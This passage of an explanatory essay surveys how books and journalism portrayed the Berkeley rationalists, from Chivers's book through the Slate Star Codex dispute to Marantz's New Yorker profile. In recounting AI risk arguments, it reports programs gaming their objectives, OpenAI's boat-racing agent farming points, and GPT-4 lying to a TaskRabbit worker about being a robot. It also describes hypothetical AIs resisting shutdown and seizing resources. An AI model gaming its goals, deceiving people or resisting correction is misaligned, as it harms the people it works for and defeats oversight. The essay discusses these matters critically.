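# How books and journalism have portrayed the Berkeley rationalist and AI safety community

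## Who are the Berkeley rationalists, and what did the first book about them say?

The rationalists are a community of people who try to notice and correct errors in their own reasoning. Many of them live in and around Berkeley, California, and many believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone. The community grew out of email lists of the late 1990s, where people discussed superhuman AI and using technology to defeat death. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, shaped the community through a long series of essays on clear thinking, which members call the Sequences. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, which became its main online forum.

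Two Berkeley nonprofits developed alongside the forum. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and its researchers work on the dangers of very capable AI. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) has run reasoning workshops since 2012. The community also overlaps heavily with effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members look for the most effective ways to do good and fund much AI safety work. Yudkowsky has also had influence well beyond Berkeley. According to The Spectator Australia (2025), he helped introduce the founders of Google DeepMind to their first funder, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called him "critical in the decision" to start that company.

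The community's central fear is that an AI could cause a catastrophe without turning evil. A computer pursues the goal its makers gave it, which may differ slightly from the goal they had in mind. The difference is a nuisance in a weak system, but it could be fatal in one far more capable than any person, because people might be unable to correct or stop it in time. Members call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

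Before 2019, outsiders learned about the rationalists mostly from magazines. Sam Frank wrote about them in Harper's in 2015, in "Come with Us If You Want to Live", and Jennifer Kahn attended a CFAR workshop for "The Happiness Code", which The New York Times Magazine ran in 2016. The British science journalist Tom Chivers published the first book about them, *The AI Does Not Hate You*, in June 2019.

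### How Chivers reported it

Chivers came to the subject by reviewing *Superintelligence* (2014) while working at the Daily Telegraph. In the book, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the danger of AI with badly chosen goals. Many reviewers joked about the Terminator, but Chivers, who had studied philosophy, followed the argument. Paul Crowley, a rationalist who worked at Google, emailed to tell him so. Chivers recalled the compliment as "That was not dreadful" on Spencer Greenberg's podcast, in *Are you a wamb or a nerd?* (2022). After the review, he read the Sequences and the archive of Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog. In 2016 he wrote a BuzzFeed article on the victory of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol, and a literary agent who liked it suggested a book about the rationalists.

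He then flew to California, rented what he described to Greenberg as a "grim Airbnb above a nightclub in Berkeley", and asked people to talk to him. Some agreed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *Book Review* (2019) that Yudkowsky, the movement's founder, apparently agreed to answer only technical questions, over Skype. The book therefore portrays him largely through his extensive published writing.

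Chivers also introduced himself under his own name on the Slate Star Codex forum on Reddit. One reader told the others to stay away, predicting a hatchet job. Alexander, who had already spoken to Chivers, offered to bet $1,000, payable to charity, that it would not be one. Chivers says the reader later conceded. The story relies on his memory and presents him favorably, but it gives a fair idea of how little the community expected from journalists, even before Alexander's dispute with The New York Times.

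In 2021, answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chivers called himself "rationalist-adjacent" and explained, "I love the community, but I'm not really part of it."

### The argument about AI

The title is half of a line by Yudkowsky. An AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", he wrote, but you consist of atoms "which it can use for something else". People would die the way woolly mammoths did, as a by-product of somebody else's plans. (The comparison is Aaronson's.)

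Chivers condensed the case for newspaper readers in The Irish Times' *Maybe the Rationalists are right*. He asks them to think of Mickey Mouse in Disney's *Fantasia* instead of the Terminator. Mickey, the sorcerer's apprentice, enchants a broom to do his chores. The broom doesn't rebel or malfunction, but it causes a disaster by doing exactly what he told it to do, because his instruction left out most of what he wanted.

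Small versions of the problem already existed in 2019. Chivers describes programs that researchers had bred by simulated evolution, keeping whichever versions scored best. One program, tasked with winning at noughts and crosses on a very large board, played moves billions of squares away from the board. Its opponents had to model a space too big for their memory, so they crashed and forfeited. Another program, tasked with sorting lists, deleted them, since an empty list contains nothing out of order. Chivers suggests that a powerful system with the same fault, if instructed to cure cancer, might launch the world's nuclear missiles, because killing everyone would eliminate tumours more quickly than learning the biochemistry.

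In the paperclip example, someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as it can, and it turns every atom in the solar system into paperclips, people included. In an interview with Ian Leslie, published as Leslie's *A.I. risk for dummies* (2023), Chivers answered the usual objection that anything so clever would realise nobody wanted this. He said the machine might understand perfectly well what people wanted, but understanding a wish is different from having it as a goal. Similarly, humans evolved a taste for sex and sugar because it helped spread their genes, and they know this but still eat ice cream for pleasure. Bostrom calls the general point the orthogonality thesis, the idea that you cannot infer a system's goals from how intelligent it is.

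Two further steps turn a mishap into a catastrophe. First, some intermediate aims are useful whatever the goal. A chess program wins more games if it has more computing power and nobody switches it off or reprograms it to play Monopoly instead. An AI that pursued any such goal hard enough would therefore tend to resist interference and gather resources, even if nobody asked it to. Second, a machine as clever as its designers should be about as good as they are at designing machines, so it could improve itself, then do so again from a higher base. The mathematician I. J. Good described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Bostrom thinks the jump from below human level to above it could take hours or days, which would leave no time to fix a mistake.

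Peter McCluskey, who had been mostly an insider since 2012, judged in *Book review* that Chivers came close to covering every claim by Yudkowsky and Bostrom that a layman could follow. But he thought Chivers gave only vague hints about why other AIs could not stop one bad AI. Leading rationalists answer that the first system past some threshold, such as human-level intelligence, would gain a decisive lead over all its rivals. McCluskey calls that position controversial. The dispute matters because in a world of many systems of similar strength, a single one with a bad goal looks more like a crime problem than an extinction threat.

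### The people, and the accusations against them

AI risk takes up only part of the book's 304 pages. Chivers also wrote seven chapters on cognitive biases, explained how rationalists use probability to revise their beliefs, and introduced effective altruism. One part of the book, "The Dark Sides", covers criticisms of the community.

Chivers told Greenberg that he had to include polyamory, the practice of having several romantic partners with everyone's knowledge, because "it is a real thing about the community". Greenberg added that polyamorists are a minority there, though a much larger one than in most places. Their exchange also raised the question of who counts as part of the community, which matters for every later portrayal. Chivers pictured concentric circles. At the centre are people who live in Berkeley group houses and earn their living inside the community, and at the edge are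 people who have read a few Slate Star Codex posts and would not call themselves rationalists. A writer who presents the centre as the whole movement will make it look much stranger than it is.

McCluskey complained that a book about rationalists "can't resist mentioning polyamory". Chivers supposed that many people would find it hard not to be jealous, but McCluskey replied that his own jealousy had disappeared once the people around him became polyamorous.

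Chivers considered whether the group is a cult and decided that it is not. He also devoted a chapter to the idea that you cannot psychoanalyse your way to the truth. This is a fair reply to some critics, because a person's odd motives for believing that AI is dangerous have no bearing on whether it is. But those motives do matter to how far an outsider who cannot check the reasoning should trust that person's judgment, and most of the book's readers were in that position.

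Neoreaction is an anti-democratic online movement whose connection to the rationalists is disputed. Chivers's explanation, as Aaronson relays it, is that moderators on most sites would have banned misogynists and white nationalists straight away, but on rationalist forums such people found nerds who would debate them politely. They gathered there and damaged the rationalists' reputation. The problem is hard to fix because hearing out an opponent's argument is close to the whole point of being a rationalist. Aaronson adds that many rationalists favour open borders and large-scale aid to poor countries, and that both Alexander and Yudkowsky condemned Donald Trump.

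This account is plausible as far as it goes, but it is also more or less the one Alexander would give, and Chivers spends only five pages on neoreaction and six on feminism. His sympathies show in the feminism chapter. In 2014 Aaronson had written a comment on his own blog about his youth, when he was so afraid of being thought a harasser that he became suicidal. Feminist bloggers attacked the comment as entitlement, and Alexander replied with a furious 10,000-word defence. Chivers calls the original comment "thoughtful and rather sweet" and then takes the reader through Alexander's side of the argument, but he doesn't explain why the critics were angry.

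### "I don't expect your children to die of old age"

The remark "I don't expect your children to die of old age" runs through the book. Chivers opened his Irish Times article with it but did not name the speaker. *Mind of its own* (2019), an editorial in the independent Anglican weekly Church Times, attributed it to "a Google engineer". In the book's closing pages, Chivers names the speaker as Paul Crowley, who had sent the first friendly email.

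The sentence has two meanings, and Crowley's fellow rationalists intend both. Superintelligent AI might arrive within the children's lifetime and kill them, or it might abolish ageing. The Church Times leader reports that Chivers found himself in tears during his research, and in the book he tells the head of CFAR, "I'm scared for my children". Late in the book he works through his divided feelings with a CFAR exercise called internal double crux, in which a person argues for each of two conflicting beliefs until it is clear what each depends on. He says it sounds "a bit mystical and self-helpy" but insists that it isn't.

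Chivers put his conclusion in numbers in The Irish Times. Surveys of AI researchers gave, on average, a 15 to 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe. Even if those estimates were ten times too high, the risk would still be 1 or 2 per cent, against roughly 0.5 per cent for the chance of his children dying in a road accident, which he worries about a good deal. The comparison depends on the surveys being reliable, and "existential catastrophe" is a looser category than Chivers's gloss on it, "everyone dead". The Church Times leader turned the average probability into a share of researchers, reporting that about a fifth of them believe human-level AI would end in extinction.

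Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You* ends on a passage that the economist Tyler Cowen quoted when he announced the book on his blog. Chivers writes that he isn't certain AI will destroy humanity, but thinks it likely enough that people can't ignore it. He credits the rationalists with making the idea respectable. He sees a "small but non-negligible probability" that people will one day look back and think that Yudkowsky, Bostrom, an old email list and LessWrong saved the world. If Crowley's prediction about Chivers's children comes true "in a good way", the rationalists may be the reason.

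The arithmetic doesn't fully support that last claim. The rationalists saved the world only if the danger was real and their efforts averted it, and the survey is evidence only about the danger. Whether they averted it is harder to judge because Yudkowsky's influence spread the warning about AI but also contributed to the beginnings of DeepMind and OpenAI, and so to the race to build advanced AI.

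Chivers's doubts show most clearly in where he gives his money. He told the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021 that his monthly donation went to GiveWell, a charity evaluator best known for recommending malaria programmes. When someone asked whether to include MIRI among three recommended charities at a large public event, Chivers, who likes MIRI, advised against it unless they were very sure, because newcomers will accept only so much weirdness at once. He has also wondered whether giving to AI safety is a case of "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle in which a stranger persuades you to hand over your wallet by promising a reward so large that even a minute chance of it seems worth taking. His own estimate of one or two per cent is far too high for the puzzle to apply.

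### Reception

The rationalists were relieved by the book. Aaronson called it a triumph, more for its method than for its treatment of AI. He knew of almost no other outsider who had tried to judge the rationalists' ideas "on a scale from true to false, rather than from quirky to offensive". Chivers made sure he could repeat a complicated argument correctly before he attacked it, and Aaronson noticed that the rationalists he challenged seemed to enjoy it. Aaronson also foresaw the main complaint, that Chivers understood the rationalists so well and agreed with them so often that he must secretly be one himself and could not claim to be detached.

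Aaronson was hardly detached himself, since the book treats him kindly. Chivers describes him as a member of the community, but Aaronson says that for years he never thought of himself as one. He says parts of it struck him as cultish, and he saw worries about AI as a distraction from climate change. He was later drawn closer, he says, by progress in machine learning, some interesting research papers on AI risk, Alexander's writing, and learning who his friends were when people attacked him online in 2014. He remained unsure whether AI would threaten civilisation in his lifetime or even within 500 years, so he praised the book without endorsing its thesis.

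McCluskey is the more useful witness on accuracy. He usually avoids books by science writers, and he found this one surprisingly careful. Again and again his reaction was "that's close, but not quite right", and he mostly blamed the rationalists for explaining themselves badly. His specific corrections matter more:

- Chivers calls Yudkowsky and the rationalists "thoroughgoing utilitarians". McCluskey says that most leading rationalists are consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, but avoid committing themselves to a single theory of which results count.
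- Chivers describes perhaps 3 per cent of what CFAR teaches. He describes it well, but misses that many members regard CFAR's work as a continuation of the fight against bias, to which he had just given seven chapters.
- Chivers reports a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a prominent effective altruist, for treaties under which companies would submit designs for human-level AI to outside scrutiny before switching them on. The only weakness he mentions is that firms might lie. McCluskey thinks the bigger trouble is volume. Developers may try a new version every day, and nobody could inspect them all.

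Other members found small errors. Chivers writes "UCLA Berkeley" for the University of California, Berkeley, and describes the "semi-death of LessWrong" without mentioning that a new team had relaunched the forum in 2017 and that it was recovering. Chris Leong, in *Book Review*, thought the book filled a gap between popular blog posts and Bostrom's difficult treatise, and recommended it as a first introduction. Aaronson had heard that some rationalists were giving copies to their relatives to explain what they were doing with their lives.

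Readers further from the community also responded favorably to the book. The futurist David Wood, in *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World* (2019), found it fair-minded and occasionally critical. He already knew about half of the material, and the book didn't change his mind about anything, but it made him curious about CFAR's courses. The Times named it one of its books of the year.

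The least enthusiastic review was Steven Poole's *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?* (2019), in The Spectator. Poole found the book "pleasantly journalistic if rather dishevelled" and preferred a new one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, as better reasoned and more orderly. He also poked fun at the rationalists, wondering whether they were one more end-of-the-world movement in technological dress, repeating a sceptic's phrase, "sex cult", and introducing Russell as "not among the cultists". But he accepted Chivers's main point, that extinction by AI deserves attention even if it is unlikely, for the same reason an asteroid does. Poole was calm partly because of a starting premise that is now dated, that the best AI of 2019 was just about better than people at chess and about as good as people at reading some medical scans.

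### After publication

The book got good reviews but did not become a bestseller. The 2021 paperback came out under a new title, *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*. Chivers explained that a new editor thought the book was more about the community than about AI, and he guessed that disappointing sales had contributed to the change. In the same discussion, Crowley said that lots of people had taken the old title to mean that AI was good. The book still had no American edition in January 2022, so it was hard to buy in California.

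When Chivers was asked in 2021 what he would add to the book, he could think only of a chapter on Occam's razor that he had cut and rather liked. His case has changed little since. In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, he gave Leslie the same examples of the noughts-and-crosses program and the cancer cure, and summed up the fear as "not that the AI becomes malicious, it's that it becomes competent". That September he defended the argument again on a podcast, in Stuart Ritchie's *The AI apocalypse debate* (2023), with Ritchie playing the sceptic.

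Chivers now put researchers' estimates of the chance of a "very bad" outcome at 5 to 15 per cent, lower than the figure he had used in 2019, and conceded that some researchers might be counting disasters short of extinction. But he also heard them talk of human-level AI arriving sooner, in 20 or 30 years, whereas an older survey had given even odds of it by 2065.

Yudkowsky, meanwhile, had stopped describing the risk in terms of small probabilities. Chivers told Leslie about an essay in which Yudkowsky more or less declared the fight lost. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises their thesis as the claim that life on Earth will end if the leading AI companies achieve their goals.

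## Why did coverage of the blog Slate Star Codex cause a lasting dispute with the press?

In 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, set out to write about Slate Star Codex, where Scott Alexander had posted more than 1,500 times since 2013. The plan didn't look hostile. Alexander recalled in *Statement on New York Times Article* that the paper was originally interested in his early warnings about the coronavirus, when he urged people to wear masks before that was standard advice. Aaronson, who had reviewed Chivers's book, knew Metz from his reporting on quantum computing and heard much the same from him. Aaronson (2021) described in *A grand anticlimax* how he spent many hours on Metz's questions and just as many persuading rationalists to talk to him.

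"Scott Alexander" is the blogger's real first and middle name. Metz had discovered his surname and said that the paper's policy obliged him to print it. On 23 June Alexander deleted the whole blog and left a single post explaining why. By his count, 513,000 people read the post, and hundreds or perhaps thousands cancelled their Times subscriptions. At his request, supporters set up *DontDoxScottAlexander.com*, a petition asking the editors to leave out his real name. (To dox someone is to publish their identity or private details against their will.) The psychologist Steven Pinker and the investor Paul Graham signed early, and Aaronson puts the final number of signatures at 8,000. Metz later wrote that he woke to "a torrent of online abuse" from some of the blog's readers, who had shared his address and phone number on Twitter.

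The Times published nothing about the blog for almost eight months. In July, The New Yorker published Gideon Lewis-Kraus's article about the quarrel, "Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media". Alexander left his job so that his notoriety would not harm his employers. In January 2021 he started a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, under his full name, Scott Siskind. Its first post, *Still Alive*, listed what he had lost in the affair, including a five-digit sum in advertising and reader donations. Three weeks later, on 13 February, the Times ran Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space".

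Tanner Greer, an essayist who had helped organise the petition, thought that people in the dispute were answering different questions without noticing. He counted seven in *The Framers and the Framed*, published on The Scholar's Stage. The first two were whether it was right to reveal the name and whether the article misrepresented the blog. A reader can think the Times was free to print the name and still find the article unfair, or the reverse.

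### Should the Times have printed the name?

Alexander wanted secrecy mainly because he thought patients who could read his daily thoughts on everything, including psychiatry, would know him too personally for treatment to work well. He also worried about strangers, because he had heard of well-known bloggers who were stalked after people learned their identities. Greer made the argument about patients more precise. Therapists try to avoid "dual relationships", in which a patient also knows the therapist in another role, and a devoted reader who came to his clinic as a patient would create one. Greer granted that Alexander could not have kept the two roles apart forever, but thought that giving one up should be Alexander's own decision.

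The Desk (2020) quoted the Times's standards editor, Philip Corbett, on the paper's general position. He said that no guidelines could cover every case, so editors balance fairness and privacy against their chief goal, "to tell readers what we know". The writer Will Wilkinson, who had been around this circle of blogs since before LessWrong existed, defended the Times more forcefully. He argued that a person's name is relevant to any story about that person, and that anyone with a search engine could find this blogger's name. He added that a binding right to pseudonymity would mean punishing people for publishing something true. He also said that people who write under their own names have a reason to consider how their words affect others.

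In January, Alexander conceded that anonymity had made him feel "safe and comfortable" but "probably wasn't literally necessary to keep me alive". He still objected to where the Times placed the burden of proof. The paper assumed it had a right to publish his name and expected him to prove exceptional harm, while he thought he had a right to anonymity that the paper could override only by showing a public interest.

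The Times never made much of a case for that interest. Earlier in 2020 it had profiled the socialist podcast Chapo Trap House and let one host keep his pseudonym. Lewis-Kraus then wrote about Alexander at length without using his surname, and the omission did not weaken the article. Wilkinson's point that the name was easy to find also supports leaving it out, since curious readers could have learned it without the Times. By the time Metz's article came out, though, Alexander had settled the matter by publishing the name himself.

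### Two portraits of one blog

Lewis-Kraus admired Alexander's writing, calling the fiction "delightfully weird" and the arguments "often counterintuitive and brilliant". He also quoted enough of Alexander's prose to convey its style, which Aaronson found lacking in the Times article.

Lewis-Kraus was harder on Alexander's defenders. He had recently written for the Times's magazine, and he found it "ludicrous" that anyone there would order an attack on a niche blogger. He wrote that stories start when a curious reporter happens to talk to an overworked editor. In his view, people who studied cognitive bias had mistaken a series of accidents for a plot. He attributed the scale of their anger to a larger struggle over who may set the terms of debate. Graham, the investor Balaji Srinivasan and others had adopted Alexander as "a mascot and a martyr", and for them the Times represented every gatekeeper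 who decides what people may say and who may say it.

This explains the investors better than Alexander, who wrote in January that he didn't think the dispute was "a left-right political issue". But the rationalists mostly took the article well. The economist David Friedman, a regular commenter on the blog, called it "long, perceptive, reasonably fair" in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*. Greer thought its criticisms were effective because Lewis-Kraus had done careful research, and he took the calm reception as proof that the blog's readers could accept criticism. It probably also helped that Lewis-Kraus had left out Alexander's surname.

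Metz instead presented the blog as "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche", which mattered because technology companies make decisions that affect millions of people. Its readers included Graham and Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, and Sam Altman of OpenAI praised it. Metz introduced the rationalists as people who re-examine the world through "cold and careful thought", and he mentioned effective altruism and the fear that AI could turn against humanity. But he gave a great deal of space to the far right, which Chivers had covered only briefly. He wrote that the blog's commenters "also included white supremacists and neo-fascists". He added that Alexander had denounced the neoreactionaries, "but he also gave them a platform", because his list of recommended blogs included one by the philosopher Nick Land, whose writing on race appeals to white nationalists.

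Several people replied that Metz had left out details that would have softened his portrayal. Aaronson said that Alexander listed Land's blog before Land's neoreactionary turn, when Land was known mainly for strange writing on AI and philosophy. He also said that Alexander had talked some right-wing readers out of voting for Trump by hearing them out. Metz didn't mention that the rationalists had been right early about the pandemic, although this was partly what had drawn him to them. Friedman complained in a comment on Greer's essay that Metz put the sentence about white supremacists between two quotations from Friedman, so that a careless reader would attribute it to him. He had actually praised civil conversation among people ranging from communists to anarcho-capitalists.

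*In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics*, by the journalist Matthew Yglesias in Slow Boring, argued that the whole article rested on a bad syllogism: influential people in Silicon Valley read Alexander, Alexander has written things about race and gender that progressives dislike, and therefore Silicon Valley is a hotbed of racism and sexism. Yglesias pointed out that the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat and the journalist Ezra Klein read the blog too. He also thought Metz had missed the rationalists' most radical idea. Alexander urges people in rich countries to give at least a tenth of their income to charities for the global poor, and regards most of what Americans argue about in politics as unimportant by comparison.

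Other writers thought Metz had chosen a real subject but approached it the wrong way. Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021) took the alliance between technology magnates and the far right seriously, but called the attempt to put Slate Star Codex at its centre "wild and tenuous". The technology journalist Eric Newcomer was more sympathetic to the Times. In *Weekend reading*, he argued that people were fighting over "some random blog" because investors such as Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen had not made clear where they stood on liberal democracy.

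Aaronson was too generous when he conceded that Metz had made no false statements and objected only to constant insinuation. Metz linked one of Alexander's posts to a 2017 memo by James Damore, whom Google fired for it, and wrote that Damore had attributed the shortage of women in technical jobs to "biological differences, not anything else". Robby Soave, in Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*, replied that Damore had repeatedly qualified the claim, with phrases such as "may in part explain". Alexander's own view was that women lose interest in technology by high school or earlier, and he has written that he knows of no average difference in ability between the sexes.

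### The sentence about Charles Murray

The most disputed passage is two sentences long. In the first, Metz wrote that in one post Alexander "aligned himself with Charles Murray, who proposed a link between race and I.Q." Murray proposed that link in *The Bell Curve*, his 1994 book with Richard Herrnstein. In the second, Metz wrote that another post mentioned Murray's belief that Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people".

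The first of those posts is about poverty. Alexander sorted attitudes towards it into four groups and placed himself among people who think that everyone is in this together but that helping the poor is really hard. Murray was the only public figure he could think of in the same group. Both men doubted that a 55-year-old trucker from Kentucky could learn to code, so both favoured a guaranteed basic income. The paragraph that mentions Murray contains nothing about race.

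Alexander complained that Metz had put Alexander's agreement with Murray about poverty next to a separate remark about Murray's racial views, leaving readers to infer that Alexander shared those views. He called this a "weirdly brazen type of falsehood", but later in his response he declined to accuse the paper of lying "exactly". He compared the article to a joke summary of *The Wizard of Oz* in which a girl kills the first person she meets and then joins three strangers to kill again. Yglesias, Soave and Aaronson all read the post as he did. Friedman noted that readers would discover the real point of agreement only if they followed the link.

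Alexander did overstate his case when he called the position he shared with Murray "unrelated". He wrote that neither of them "would dare reduce all class differences to heredity", which implies that heredity explains some of them, and Aaronson called the position "hereditarian leftism". *The Bell Curve* is largely about class and inherited ability, so the post is closer to the book than Alexander acknowledged. It still makes no claim about race, which was the only subject Metz mentioned when describing Murray to his readers.

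One defence of Metz is that his general impression was right. Yglesias, who disliked the article, thought it odd that Metz had chosen this example when Alexander had written things about race that really were controversial. In one post Alexander calculated that the money protesters spent on bus fares to Black Lives Matter marches could have saved ten times as many Black lives as the marches if they had given it to a malaria charity. A reporter who wanted to show Times readers an opinion they would object to could have quoted that post accurately.

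Wilkinson offered a fuller defence. He supposed that Metz, having watched a man destroy his own blog over a surname, naturally wondered what he was hiding. The paper's rules kept Metz from speculating about motives, but he could describe the opinions that a psychiatrist might not want his patients to find. Wilkinson also cited a private email exchange that had leaked that month. By his account, Alexander admitted in it that he found a lot worthwhile in neoreactionary thought, and that he criticised its authors harshly in public partly to keep people from suspecting this. If that is a fair summary, Metz had more reason to be suspicious than Alexander's defenders allowed. But the emails concern neoreaction and don't change what Alexander wrote about truckers and basic income, so the passage is misleading even if other evidence shows that Metz's suspicions were sound.

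### Was it retaliation?

Alexander believed that the Times had misrepresented him to punish him for objecting in public. He wrote that people "in the know" had warned him to expect this, and he guessed that Metz had acted under pressure from the paper. He named no source and offered no other evidence. Three weeks earlier he had given a milder account, saying that nobody at the paper bore him ill will at first and that the reporting turned towards his enemies only after he deleted the blog. His contacts in the news business had told him that even this was not necessarily sinister.

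Hardly anyone outside the community accepted the theory, even among people who thought the article was bad. Yglesias found it too conspiratorial, and Greer called talk of hit jobs silly. Greer quoted the journalist Elizabeth Spiers, who wrote that people at the Times were "not thinking about Scott or the site at all". He argued instead that reporters have to reduce a complicated subject to a single frame, and that Times editors often choose the frame before the reporting starts. He cited Michael Cieply, a former Times editor, who recalled reporters scrambling to match their stories to what staff called "the narrative". In Greer's account, Metz had little time and fitted the rationalists into a ready-made story about technology, race and gender.

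Greer's explanation does not assume malice, and it fits both the Damore error and the Murray passage. Friedman took a middle view. He thought the article contained too much praise to be a simple hatchet job, but that Metz had written it to make Alexander look worse than the evidence justified. Metz was still defending the article in March 2024, in an interview with the rationalist blogger Zack M. Davis.

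### Talking to reporters

Alexander asked his readers not to make trouble for Metz, but Greer was less forgiving. He argued that a Times reporter can determine what millions of people think of a small group, and what anyone who looks it up will find first. He thought such a group has to be able to impose consequences for careless coverage, because nobody else will. The problem with this as a rule appeared in the summer of 2020, when readers spread Metz's phone number over an article he had not yet published.

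In his first reaction to the article, Aaronson said he would go on talking to journalists, even to Metz. Commenters on his blog argued with him, and he added a note saying that they had changed his mind. One commenter advised giving long interviews only to reporters whom a trusted friend could vouch for, and treating the others like the police. The commenter made an exception for Chivers, who had reached people through Paul Crowley. Aaronson also regretted giving Metz rationalists' email addresses without asking them first. He concluded that a call from a reporter is routine for a tenured professor but not for people without that protection.

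These were individual decisions, and they did not stop reporters from covering the community in Berkeley. Metz wrote about it again in 2025, in an article on Lighthaven, its conference centre.

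## How do reporters who visited Berkeley describe the scene and its beliefs?

Until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people outside the Bay Area had heard the argument that AI could kill everyone. In December 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked each guest at a Senate forum, including the head of MIRI, how likely AI was to end in doom. Reporters began visiting Berkeley to meet the people who had been worrying about this for years.

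Andrew Marantz gives the most detailed account in *O.K., Doomer* (2024), which appears on The New Yorker's website as "Among the A.I. Doomsayers". A doomer is someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and the label is often unfriendly. While Chivers had learned about the rationalists largely by reading their work, Marantz attended several dinners at the West Berkeley apartment of Katja Grace, the lead researcher at the nonprofit AI Impacts, and another at a group house near the Oakland border.

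He also wrote about the doomers' opponents, the effective accelerationists, or e/accs, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. In November 2023 the movement's leaders threw a party for 300 people at a San Francisco nightclub, under a banner reading "ACCELERATE, OR DIE". The musician Grimes, who played house music there, told the crowd that she disagreed with the party's sentiment.

### What people said over dinner

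People at these gatherings ask one another, "What's your p(doom)?" Marantz defines p(doom) as the probability that AI will annihilate everyone if it becomes smarter than people. Paul Crowley, who had told Chivers not to expect his children to die of old age, put his at "well above eighty per cent". Yudkowsky's was 99 per cent. Grace would say only that hers was between 10 and 90 per cent, because she was deeply uncertain and thought any honest person was too. The other guests that evening didn't want to commit to a number. The investor Marc Andreessen, by contrast, had written "p(Doom) = 0" in his X profile.

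These figures are hard to compare because people who agree about the risks can still define p(doom) differently and so give different numbers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will become smarter than people, and a 20 per cent chance that such an AI would kill everyone. By Marantz's definition, which assumes that AI does become smarter than people, that person's p(doom) is 20 per cent. But many people use the term for the overall chance of catastrophe, which in this case is 10 per cent, and some also count disasters that fall short of extinction.

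Grace didn't need to know where in her range the truth lay to support her conclusion, because she considered even a 10 per cent chance of extinction "unacceptably high". Her argument is weakest at the lower bound. Somebody who thinks the risk is one in a million will want to know why it has to be at least one in ten, and Marantz doesn't pursue that.

Crowley told the table that people are building machines that might become vastly smarter than they are, and that this seems pretty dangerous. Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, asked whether intelligence was dangerous in itself. Grace pointed out that mice do fine in a world with elephants. Michael Nielsen, an expert on quantum computing, added that rabbits are cleverer than myxomatosis, a viral disease that kills them. The people at the table were testing their own side's argument for fun, much as Aaronson had noticed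 when Chivers challenged them.

Marantz also had better examples than Chivers of AI going wrong. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game. It circled a lagoon collecting points, repeatedly catching fire and hitting other boats, and never finished the race. In tests before the release of GPT-4, the model asked a worker on the odd-job site Taskrabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. Neither case comes close to extinction, but in the second a commercial product deceived a real person.

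### Shared houses and shared money

"It's certainly a small world," Marantz writes, and he gives examples of its close ties. Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014 with Paul Christiano, then a computer science student at Berkeley, as an offshoot of MIRI. Two of their six housemates were among its first employees. Christiano later worked at OpenAI, then left to start a safety nonprofit that tested OpenAI's models.

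Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had funded nearly every AI safety project. In 2017 it also gave OpenAI $30 million and received a board seat. At the time, the foundation's head was living with Christiano and had close personal ties to another OpenAI employee. Someone at an organisation the foundation supports told Marantz about once asking what its conflict-of-interest policy was. "They just laughed," the person said. The source is anonymous and the remark is hard to check, but the grant and the board seat are documented.

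Scott Alexander had already made fun of the arrangement. He asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists going to the same "fossil fuel community parties", until perhaps Greta Thunberg got bored of protesting and became a coal baron. Timnit Gebru, a former Google computer scientist who now criticises the industry, was less amused. She told Marantz that "the same people cycle between selling AGI utopia and doom", and that the billionaires who build the supposedly lethal systems also pay for the warnings about them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any mental task a person can.)

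Gebru's criticism is a good reason to examine the doomers' independence, but it applies to some of them more than others. MIRI's leaders want the companies to stop, and companies gain little from that message. The community's close ties also make the evidence harder to weigh. AI Impacts ran a widely cited survey in which, as Marantz puts it, about half of AI researchers thought their tools "might" cause destruction across civilisation. People cite the survey as the view of the wider field, but the group that wrote the questions grew out of MIRI. The word "might" could also mean either a remote chance or a likely one.

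Marantz also included the views of sceptics who are not hostile. The AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus doubted that humans would go extinct but thought an AI incident could plausibly kill one or two per cent of the population. Aaronson, by then on leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI, said that Yudkowsky had become fatalistic just as many others were growing more hopeful that researchers could make progress.

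### "A delusional bubble"

Marantz doesn't decide who is right. He writes that the scene "may or may not be a delusional bubble" and that we will find out in a few years. But he is fond of the doomers. The residents of the group house, many of whom had Jewish ancestry, had replaced the Sabbath prayers with their own rituals, including a singalong about supply lines and grocery stores. After dinner, people cuddled in the living room while children ran about. Marantz calls this the American Dream and places the residents in a long line of "moral weirdos" that includes Kant. He is more critical of the e/accs and suggests that some of them invented an ideology because their salaries depended on having one.

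The article pleased many of its subjects. One effective altruist recommended it as "honest, balanced, and even funny", and called it "surprisingly good". Crowley was less satisfied and published a response, complaining mainly that Marantz had focused on the people he interviewed instead of their ideas.

Crowley had a point. Marantz begins with Grace's air purifiers, her stock of tinned food and the titles on her bookshelves, and he lets the objections at dinner pass as jokes. The usual reply to the objection about elephants and mice is that elephants have no use for what mice need, whereas an AI might compete with people for resources. Marantz mentions an AI that turns nearby atoms, including those in people, into computer chips, but he doesn't connect it with Grace's remark. A reader of the article gets to know these people quite well but still can't tell whether to be afraid. Chivers tried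 to answer that question, though he was much closer to their side.

### Lighthaven as a temple

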